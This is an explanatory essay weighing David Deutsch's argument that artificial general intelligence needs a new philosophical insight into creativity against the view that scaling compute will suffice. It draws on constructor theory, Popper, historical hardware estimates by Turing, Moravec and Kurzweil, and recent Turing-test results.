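# Computing power or creative insight: David Deutsch's view of what artificial general intelligence needs, and the case for scaling

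## The two views and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer program with the general intellectual abilities of a person, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Most work towards it now consists of training neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes to fit examples, whereas older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Many AI developers and forecasters expect AGI to come from training neural networks on ever larger computers. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch disagrees, holding that AGI needs an explanation of how people create new ideas, that nobody has one, and that more hardware will not supply it.

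The strongest case for the scaling view is that networks of a few known designs have improved steadily as developers gave them more data and more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a program. The improvement has been regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to it. Without any new theory of intelligence, networks gained abilities that critics had said were out of reach, and nobody has shown where the improvement must stop. Engineers will keep refining their methods, but on this view refinements come routinely wherever enough people and machines are at work, so the supply of compute mostly decides how soon AGI comes.

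The insight view starts from people's ability to create new explanations. On this view, making a program faster or larger does not give it an ability that its design lacks. Some possible program must be able to create explanations, since a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate a brain. But somebody has to understand what creativity is to write that program. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch found it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

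Anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to favor one view or decide how much weight to give each. On the scaling view, a forecaster can estimate how much compute AGI takes, project spending and chip performance, and work out the year when that much compute will be available. On the insight view, the same calculation gives, at best, the year when the hardware will be ready for a program that nobody knows how to write. The idea needed to write it might come next month or not for a century, and a record test score by an existing system hardly changes the odds. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the record of a talk Deutsch gave to a Cambridge audience, Deutsch and Siskin call AGI inevitable but very hard, and they see no sign that it is imminent.

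Deutsch made his name in quantum computing. In 1985 he published the first full treatment of a universal quantum computer, a machine that would use quantum physics to simulate any physical system. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, counted this work among "major and lasting contributions to science". The work is a reason to consider his views on AI, but he himself regards building an AGI as a problem of philosophy, and his case has to be judged on its arguments.

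### Two meanings of AGI

Most forecasters define an AGI as a machine that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do, regardless of how it does the work. One can check, at least roughly, whether a machine meets this definition by giving it the work and comparing its results with people's.

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of what exists and how and why it behaves as it does, rather than a rule that only predicts. He uses "AGI" to mean a program that thinks, and concludes that it would be a person with a person's rights. His use of "creativity" includes new problems and aims as well as new answers.

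Deutsch explains the difference through chess. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree, which is far too big to search to the end. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from restricting the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to go for the most interesting continuation instead, or invent a different game, or refuse to play.

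Some of the dispute is therefore about what "AGI" means. A system might do most paid work to a professional standard, including keeping accounts, drafting contracts and writing routine software, but never produce an explanation people did not already have. Many forecasters would call it AGI or something close, and it would have the same effect on wages whatever it was called. Deutsch would not call it AGI, and he could accept every fact about its performance without changing his position.

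A program could also be an AGI by Deutsch's definition and fail the forecasters' test. Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, so a newly made one might know very little, and it might decline to work. He also argues that prehistoric people could already think creatively, but their way of life barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed innovation. A program in that condition would fail the test too.

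Deutsch and supporters of scaling still disagree about a matter of fact once their terms are clear. "Nearly all cognitive work" includes scientific research, which includes finding explanations that nobody has thought of before. A machine that did this as well as good scientists do would be creative in Deutsch's sense, however it was made. The strongest form of the scaling view is that enlarging and refining known methods will produce such a machine, and Deutsch denies this.

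Deutsch says that an AGI has no fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. He distrusts the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. His reasons are that the test needs a judge who can think, and that a program that fools the judge for longer is not necessarily closer to being a person. Like Turing, he supposes that we will know an AGI when we see one. His definition is therefore little use for a forecasting question, which needs a criterion that strangers can apply on a stated day. It also makes the insight view hard to refute, because a defender can respond to each new performance by denying that any explanation went into it.

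### Measuring compute

Forecasters count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. For the networks behind language models, a simple rule gives the approximate total for training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. Tokens are the pieces into which developers cut the training text, each typically a short word or part of a longer one. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to six.

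Training an invented but realistic network with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years. Ten thousand such chips working together would need three and a half days. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the total FLOP.

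The rule leaves out some of the calculation that relates distant parts of a long text to one another. In designs that switch on only part of the network for each token, it should count only the active parameters. It also excludes test-time compute, which a trained model uses to answer a question, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts. FLOP measure how much arithmetic a program does, and two programs with the same total can have completely different abilities. Deutsch can therefore accept every number above and deny that it bears on AGI. The scaling side replies that, in practice, the performance of trained networks has followed the total quite closely.

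### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch follows Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, on where explanations come from. Popper held that people form theories by guessing at solutions to problems, never by deriving them from observations. They then look for faults in each guess by argument and experiment. They keep a guess that survives, but only until someone finds a better criticism or a better guess.

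Deutsch (2012) gives the neutrino as an example in *Constructor Theory*. In the 1920s, physicists were studying beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. The particles they knew about had less total energy after the decay than before it, so energy seemed not to be conserved. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle, which no instrument had detected, was carrying away the missing energy.

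Physicists then criticized these ideas. Deutsch says that merely stating that something undetected might be carrying off the energy, or that energy might not be conserved, is a research proposal and not an explanation. If Pauli's particle had only rescued the principle of energy conservation, physicists would have dropped both the particle and the principle. They kept both because they could soon use the particle to explain other observations, and nobody produced a good explanation without conservation of energy. Physicists really might have abandoned the principle, since other experiments on beta decay later led them to abandon parity invariance, roughly the idea that the laws of physics are the same for left and right.

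Fitting a better curve to the electron measurements would not have produced Pauli's guess that there was a new particle. Deutsch has the same complaint about Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. He argues that it can choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, but cannot create a new one. A defender of scaling can answer that Pauli built his guess from familiar parts (a particle, a lack of charge and the conservation of energy), and that a network trained on all of physics might do the same. The example does not rule this out, since it shows only that the idea of the particle was not in the measurements.

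Evolution also works by trial and error, but Chiara Marletto, an Oxford physicist and Deutsch's main collaborator, distinguishes it from thought in her book *The Science of Can and Can't* (the passage appears in The Marginalian's *A General Theory of Possibility*, 2021). Each step of natural selection must produce an animal that lives long enough to reproduce, so evolution cannot reach a useful design if every route to it passes through animals that would die too soon. A thinker can go through any number of bad ideas on the way to a good one.

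### Constructor theory

Deutsch and Marletto also work on constructor theory, a programme in fundamental physics, and they use it to explain what knowledge is and what it can do. Physicists normally explain the world by working out what will happen from initial conditions and laws of motion. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) gives Deutsch and Marletto's basic principle, which is that all other laws of physics can be expressed as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why.

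They call a transformation of this kind a task and write it as a set of inputs with their outputs. Flipping a bit, for example, is the task {0 → 1, 1 → 0}. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and keep its ability to perform it again. Catalysts and car factories come close. The second condition is strict enough to exclude a machine whose battery dies on its hundredth run. After the ninety-ninth run, the machine was not a constructor for the task, because one more run left it unable to continue. The same argument applies to each earlier run, so it never was one. The machine without its battery may still be a constructor for a different task whose inputs include a charged battery.

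Real devices wear out and make errors, so Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, calls a task possible when the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it or how well the device could keep its ability to do so. In Nautilus' *Our Little Life Is Rounded with Possibility* (2021), an extract from her book, her example of something impossible is the perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy forbids. Her other example, the steam engine, was possible long before anybody built one, so calling something possible in this sense does not predict when it will happen.

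Deutsch defines knowledge physically, as information that, once embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain there. Knowledge in this sense doesn't need a knower. Some sequences in bacterial DNA, for example, have stayed almost unchanged for more than three billion years, while continents have moved and rocks have worn away. Deutsch's own example is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians kept as a monument by replacing each plank as it rotted. Eventually every plank and every Athenian had been replaced, but ideas about the ship's shape and why it was worth preserving lasted and kept causing the repairs.

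This notion is wider than the one in Deutsch's definition of AGI, since a gene embodies knowledge but doesn't explain anything. In his physics paper, Deutsch refers readers to his philosophical book for what makes an explanation good. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) describes the theory of knowledge as still under development.

Constructor theory contributes one claim to the dispute over AGI, that anything physics permits can be achieved with the right knowledge. Deutsch argues for this by contradiction, starting with a physically possible task that some obstacle prevents. If more knowledge or wealth would remove the obstacle, it is only a local difficulty. If no knowledge could ever remove it, that fact is itself a law of nature, so the task was impossible after all. He also infers from the universality of computation that physics permits an AGI. Together,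 the two claims imply that people can build one if they find out how.

That is a weaker conclusion than it sounds. Much of it follows from the definition of "possible", and Deutsch accepts that a possible task may never get done. The argument also does not favour ideas over hardware, and someone who thinks AGI needs only a thousand times more chips can accept all of it. Deutsch counts a lack of wealth among the local difficulties, and he defines wealth as the set of transformations one can perform without creating new knowledge, so a data centre counts as wealth.

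Deutsch's argument also gives no estimate of the compute that AGI would need. He defines what a programmable computer can do by assuming that it has an unlimited supply of extra memory. No computer design is the most efficient for every calculation, so if the definition included limits on time and memory, no computer would count as universal. He does think that constructor theory could deal with resources in principle. For example, if the task is to turn a mass of hydrogen into a fixed mass of gold, a line on a graph of hydrogen against energy separates the possible tasks from the impossible ones and shows the least energy required. A similar line for AGI, with FLOP on one axis, would settle a good part of the dispute, but Deutsch has not derived one.

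The theory is also a conjecture, as its founders say. Marletto and colleagues review the tests so far, including a single-photon experiment on how a task can be possible and its reverse impossible under laws that work equally well in both directions of time. In their conclusion, they propose future work in physics and biology but none on AI. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) raises an objection to the theory's foundations. Two of Deutsch's principles are that acting on one system leaves a distant one unchanged, and that a network of possible tasks is itself possible. The objection is that keeping both requires a fully local and fully compositional version of quantum theory, and the work reports no known version of this kind. Deutsch has pointed to local formulations that he considers compatible. His argument about obstacles rests on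 neither principle, so how this disagreement is resolved matters little for AGI.

### Two questions and four positions

Whether AGI needs a new idea is a separate question from whether it needs vast compute, meaning at least as much as the largest training runs use. People often argue as if answering one settled the other, but a program might depend on a great discovery and also need a building full of chips to run.

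| New idea needed? | Vast compute needed? | A holder | What mainly sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Gwern Branwen | Growth in compute |
| Yes | Yes | Demis Hassabis | Whichever arrives later |
| Yes | No | David Deutsch (by inference) | The discovery |
| No | No | Nobody prominent | Engineering effort |

Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in 2020 for what he called the scaling hypothesis. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AGI will probably require both scaling as far as possible and one or two more breakthroughs. The view in the last row is consistent, but anyone who held it would have to explain why no small laboratory has already built an AGI.

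Deutsch's place in the table is less certain than it looks, because his arguments would fit the second row as well as the third. If they succeed, they show that compute is not enough. Neither *Constructor Theory* nor *Beyond Reward and Punishment* gives a figure for the compute an AGI needs. In the second, Deutsch says that technology can even out differences of speed and memory between human and artificial thinkers, which suggests that he does not see hardware as the obstacle. In the essay from the Oxford Martin School, he adds that the information for achieving human creativity must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. That bears on the length of the program, but a short program can take an enormous amount of calculation to run.

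How suddenly AGI would arrive depends partly on which of those two rows is right. If only the idea is missing, computers far larger than an AGI program needs may already be running when somebody has the idea. This situation is called a hardware overhang, and it could let the discovery have large effects almost at once. If the program also needs vast compute, its discoverers would first need access to a data centre.

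## 1950–2005: estimates of how large a computer a mind needs

Anyone who thinks hardware is what holds back AGI needs to estimate how much is enough. Alan Turing did so when the world had only a handful of computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of how well one could do in the imitation game, the original version of the Turing test. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

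### Turing's billion bits

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favored the low end, and guessed that people use most of their capacity to retain visual impressions and very little for higher thinking. He concluded that 10⁹ bits would probably be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. That is half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he worked with. He thought computers were already fast enough, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

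Turing expected engineers to deliver the storage, and he called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the machine if they discarded nothing. This plan requires a great deal of labour but no discovery and no enormous computer, a position that nobody prominent holds today.

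Turing wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little built-in mechanism that programmers could easily write something like it. They would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This resembles evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a cure. Turing also expected the teacher to know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

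Both sides of the present dispute can therefore cite Turing. A modern neural network is much like his child machine, since a fairly short program sets it up, training supplies nearly everything else, and its developers understand little of what it has learned. Deutsch's side can point out that somebody still has to find the right child program, and that Turing thought this was harder than building the computer.

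Turing compared minds to atomic piles to suggest how originality might depend on size. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance grows. Most human minds, he suggested, produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" too. He didn't offer the comparison as a serious argument, and thought that only running the test at the end of the century could give his forecast satisfactory support.

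### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent much longer on the brain's capacity. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he found that the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, thought existing computers were powerful enough. McCarthy thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The computers they were arguing about executed roughly a million instructions a second.

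Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or motion in its own patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10⁶ × 10 = 10⁷ detections a second.
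2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In 1998 a typical AI program could use about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second, so it needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate Moravec saw in the late 1990s, computers would reach that speed in about 2016; at one every eighteen months, in 2024; and at one every two years, in 2033. Moravec forecast that machines costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough by about 2008, but doubted that anyone would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do.

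The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the whole brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could replace all of it as efficiently as they had replaced edge detection. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume gives a much lower estimate. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and the retina 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹² instructions a second. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimates had risen from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and then to 10¹⁴. His predicted dates for human equivalence had changed too. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought it possible by the next decade.

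Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured it, and Moravec could have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

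In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) draws the opposite lesson from chess. He argues that chess programs substitute huge amounts of calculation for understanding. Whenever a computer needs far more calculation than a person to do a task equally well, he says, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently.

Moravec had better evidence from the history of his own field. Robots whose computers ran a million instructions a second could track a white line, and those with a hundred million could follow a road. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, moved to cheaper machines and stayed at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this account,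 AI had disappointed people for thirty years because its researchers had computers about as powerful as an insect's nervous system.

He also noticed that methods changed as the machines grew. Small programs worked best when written by hand, but larger ones had too many settings for a programmer to adjust and worked better when they learned from examples. He expected manufacturers to train robot minds on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the result into every robot they sold.

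### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He collected estimates for several parts of the brain, including Moravec's for the retina, and scaled each up to the whole brain. The results ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and he adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He calculated that even if his estimate were a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years, because hardware was improving so fast.

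That reassurance covers only the hardware. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part. He proposed to get it by studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a critical summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases that held the scans were both doubling every year, and researchers were quickly turning such data into working models of brain regions. Kurzweil therefore concluded that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

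AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures the progress of software in years or compares it with that of hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time. Anyone who accepts Popper's account of knowledge can object more deeply that a yearly doubling of scanner resolution measures only how fast data arrive. To treat it as a rate of progress in understanding, Kurzweil has to assume that explanations follow from data more or less on schedule, which Popper and Deutsch deny. The programs that learned to converse in the 2020s learned from text and owed little to brain scans.

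### What programs could do when the hardware arrived

Turing, Moravec and Kurzweil each expected the programs to come by a different route. Turing and Moravec expected them at about the same time as the hardware, while Kurzweil expected them about a decade after the hardware could be bought for $1,000. Their forecasts have a mixed record.

| Estimate | Hardware that reached it | What programs could do |
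|---|---|---|
| Turing: 10⁹ bits of storage | Ordinary PCs, about 2000 | Keep up a conversation for a question or two |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ instructions a second | IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, 2005; a $1,000 graphics card, 2018 | In 2005, narrow tasks only; by 2018, recognise images and speech well but converse badly |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations a second | Japan's K computer, 2011; no $1,000 machine by 2025 | In 2011, win a television quiz; by 2025, pass a five-minute Turing test |

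Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics card reaches about 10¹⁴ operations a second only in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. A general-purpose processor is still far slower. Kurzweil's price was too optimistic, since Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost $2,000 in 2025, performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second even by Nvidia's most generous count.

Turing's hardware forecast was good. According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), PCs with 10⁹ bits of main memory became common around the turn of the millennium. The program he predicted did not appear. In *What Next?* (1999), his Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Jim Gray judged that the field was still some distance from passing the test. A writer for American Heritage (2001) who had judged the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, could always tell program from person after a couple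 of questions. One program, which claimed to own two cats, replied "Guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers" when he asked it twice how it felt about declawing.

By 2009 the best contestant had fooled 3 of 12 interrogators, or 25 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast requires. This wasn't much of an achievement, because ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, later convinced 23 per cent of interrogators in a separate experiment.

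The insight view takes its main evidence from these years. Computers had as much memory as Turing predicted by the date he gave, and Blue Gene/L exceeded Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed. But its owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons and materials, and nobody knew how to make it think. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were needed, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Deutsch's essay from the Oxford Martin School also counts Turing's forecast of thinking machines among the field's failed prophecies.

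The missing programs are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Turing may have set his figure too low. And no one tried and failed to train a very large neural network on Blue Gene/L, so we can learn little from its years of service about whether training at that scale would have worked.

Supporters of scaling can point to the progress made once researchers could afford powerful hardware. The standard way of training neural networks, by passing errors backwards through the layers, had been familiar since the 1980s. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used it to win the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network on two graphics cards that together did about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, which was about Deep Blue's speed and a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. The network also had newer design features, so the timing alone cannot show how much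 of the success came from compute. But learning programs did take over as computers became more powerful, as Moravec had predicted.

Conversation followed about a decade later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a program at once and then say which was the person. When told to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the person 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent. Both were well above the 30 per cent Turing had predicted, though twenty-five years later than he expected. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed for.

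A longer conversation may be much harder to fake. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for a person. Temtsin concludes that it is premature to claim that a program has passed. But the program was the older GPT-4, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole difference. Turing's forecast specified five minutes of questioning, and by that standard it has come true.

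Matching a brain's speed also turned out to be the wrong target because training takes far more computation than running the finished program. Training the 100-billion-parameter network, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about 380 years on a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. A factory computer like the one he imagined, a thousand times as fast, would finish in under five months. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra later based her forecast on the computation needed for training, starting from a newer estimate of the brain's computation by Joseph Carlsmith. If training sets the hardware requirement, the hardware was not ready in 2005, and the absence of AGI then is poor evidence that an idea was missing.

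A child learns to talk in a few years. If a network needs the equivalent of 380 years of a brain's computation to do the same, McCarthy's reasoning about chess implies that its designers still lack something the child's brain has. Supporters of scaling can answer that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance. But the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far fewer than the number of parameters in such a network, so whatever evolution passed on must be compact.

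## 1985–2012: Deutsch's argument that an idea is missing

John McCarthy thought that AI was short of fundamental ideas, but he offered this as an expert's judgement. David Deutsch has an argument for it. He built it up in a 1985 paper on quantum computers, in the chapter on artificial creativity in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and in "Creative Blocks", the full text of his 2012 essay, which the magazine Aeon published. He never laid it out as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

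1. A general-purpose computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain, so some possible program is an AGI.
2. General-purpose computers differ from one another only in speed and memory. An AGI therefore needs no special kind of machine, and a larger machine does not add a new kind of ability.
3. People do not derive explanations from data. They guess them and then criticise the guesses, so a program that only extracts patterns from data will not create any.
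4. Nobody can specify creativity by saying which outputs a program should produce, because a new explanation is one that nobody has thought of yet.
5. Every known way of writing programs depends on a specification of that kind, or on an automatic test of the outputs. None of them leads to an AGI, however well the resulting programs perform.
6. Somebody must therefore work out how creativity works before anyone can program it, and that is a problem for philosophy.

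Deutsch writes in the book that once somebody has solved the philosophical problem, "programming it will not be difficult". *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) reproduces the passage.

### Possible at what cost

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that one simple machine, given the right program, can carry out any calculation that people would naturally call computable. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, replaced this rather vague conjecture with a claim about physics. He proposed that a universal computer, handling only a finite amount at each step, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A simulation is perfect in his sense if the computer and the system, prepared in matching states, would give the same statistics for any measurement.

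Turing's own machine fails this standard in classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so even a swinging pendulum has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch designed a quantum version of the machine and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system whose quantum state space has a finite number of dimensions. The theory of black holes suggests that whatever lies inside a closed surface, such as a skull, meets that condition. If the surface has area A, the number of distinguishable states inside it is at most

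N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant.

In 1985 Deutsch left open whether nature obeys his principle "until the state space and dynamics of the universe are understood better". By 2012 he was saying that he had proved the universality of computation in the 1980s, in extracts from the full essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Strictly, he had proved that quantum theory is compatible with universality. Roger Penrose, who communicated the 1985 paper to the Royal Society, later argued that brains exploit undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. Deutsch finds this implausible, and hardly anyone on either side of the scaling dispute relies on it.

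*Why no AGI?*, a reply to the full essay on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, raises a different doubt. A computer that can reproduce any arrangement of atoms might still miss things that exist only at the level of purposes and meanings. Nobody can define a game or a vehicle by listing arrangements of atoms, for example, because almost anything can serve as a vehicle. But people deal with games and vehicles using brains made of atoms, and a simulation of all the signals in a brain would include whatever the brain does when it recognises a game. The makers would not learn from the simulation which of those signals amounted to creativity, so they could run a mind this way and still not understand it.

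Universality is also limited in that it sets no bound on the time and memory required. In the Oxford Martin School's version of the essay, a computer can emulate any physical object if it is "given enough time and memory". By the black-hole formula, recording which state the contents of a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, about the size of a head, are in could take more than 10⁶⁸ bits, roughly one for every atom in the Milky Way. A useful simulation of a brain surely needs far fewer, but Deutsch's result would hold even if it didn't.

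Deutsch's own universal quantum computer illustrates why speed matters. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as Turing's machine, and people want to build one because it would compute some of them faster. In the 1985 paper, Deutsch imagines a stock-market program that takes a day to run, and an investor whose best strategy depends on the results of two runs. An ordinary processor needs two days, so its answer always arrives too late. A quantum processor can work on both runs at once, and on about half of all days it produces the answer within the day. On the other days it reports failure and the investor stays out of the market. The average time per answer is no shorter, but the investor now gets some answers in time to use them.

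Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made the general case in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a calculation needs grow with the size of the problem. One of his examples is a program that could, in principle, pass the Turing test by looking up a stored reply to everything the judge has typed so far. But a judge who types 100 words, with only ten sensible choices for each, could type 10¹⁰⁰ different things, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. So the serious question is whether a program of reasonable size could pass.

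Deutsch's appeal to universality cannot rule out a hardware limit on AGI. If the smallest creative program needs more compute than anyone has, then hardware is holding AGI back, even if other things are too. The claim that computers differ only in speed and memory doesn't count against the scaling view either, because its supporters want to buy more of both.

### What Deutsch says about existing computers

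In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch compares his laptop with the machine in Turing's forecast. The laptop has over a thousand times the memory Turing asked for, counting the hard drive, and is about a million times as fast. Deutsch is sure that somebody could program it to think, and he says that thinking might need as little as Turing estimated, so he fairly clearly believes AGI does not need vast compute. But he makes no estimate of his own and gives no reason to trust Turing's.

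He came closest to giving a reason in the interview *David Deutsch*, where he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that hardware limits on people "boil down to speed and memory capacity". He guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could make the intricate changes to its neurons. The ape has much less memory, but people never use all of theirs. During the interview, for instance, he was not using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. He added that the experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside a deficient brain.

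Deutsch's remark is weak evidence about the size of an AGI, because it concerns only the computing resources needed to run a mind, and training one may take far more. A person who isn't playing the piano can do without knowing how to play for an hour, but might have needed a great deal of memory to learn to think.

Others who share this intuition have estimated the hardware an AGI would need. According to the forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AGI could probably run on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, with 16 gigabytes of memory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks a home computer from 1995 would be enough. Byrnes compares simulating every neuron in a brain to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The comparison illustrates why simulating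 a brain may be a wasteful way to create a mind, but it doesn't establish how much computing power an efficient program would need.

If the low estimates of the compute AGI needs are right, there is already a hardware overhang, and a newly discovered program could run on millions of existing machines. Some people argue that inventing AGI early would be safer because less spare compute would be available to it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives this argument little weight if the requirement is low.

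### Universal explainers

Deutsch thinks people are also universal in a way that goes beyond computation. He calls them universal explainers because they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. His main argument for this, which the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

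Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, they can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If they lack something no added hardware could supply, part of the world is permanently inexplicable to them, a claim he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that every AGI will also be a universal explainer, and so no different in kind from a human.

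Participants in the discussion disputed both halves of the claim. One pointed out that people's memories are finite, so some theories may not fit, and another replied that people can make more memory when they need it. But extra memory may not bring understanding. One participant said that in kindergarten he could have learned all the symbol manipulations in an application of group theory to semiconductors without having any idea what they were for. Writing them in a notebook would not have helped him understand them. Another said the claim was impossible to check, because nobody can give an example of a thought that people cannot think.

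The case for universal explainers is therefore weaker than the case for universal computers, which rests on a mathematical proof within quantum theory. But Deutsch's conclusion about AI doesn't depend on people being universal explainers. A program that could explain everything people can explain, and nothing more, would still be an AGI in his sense.

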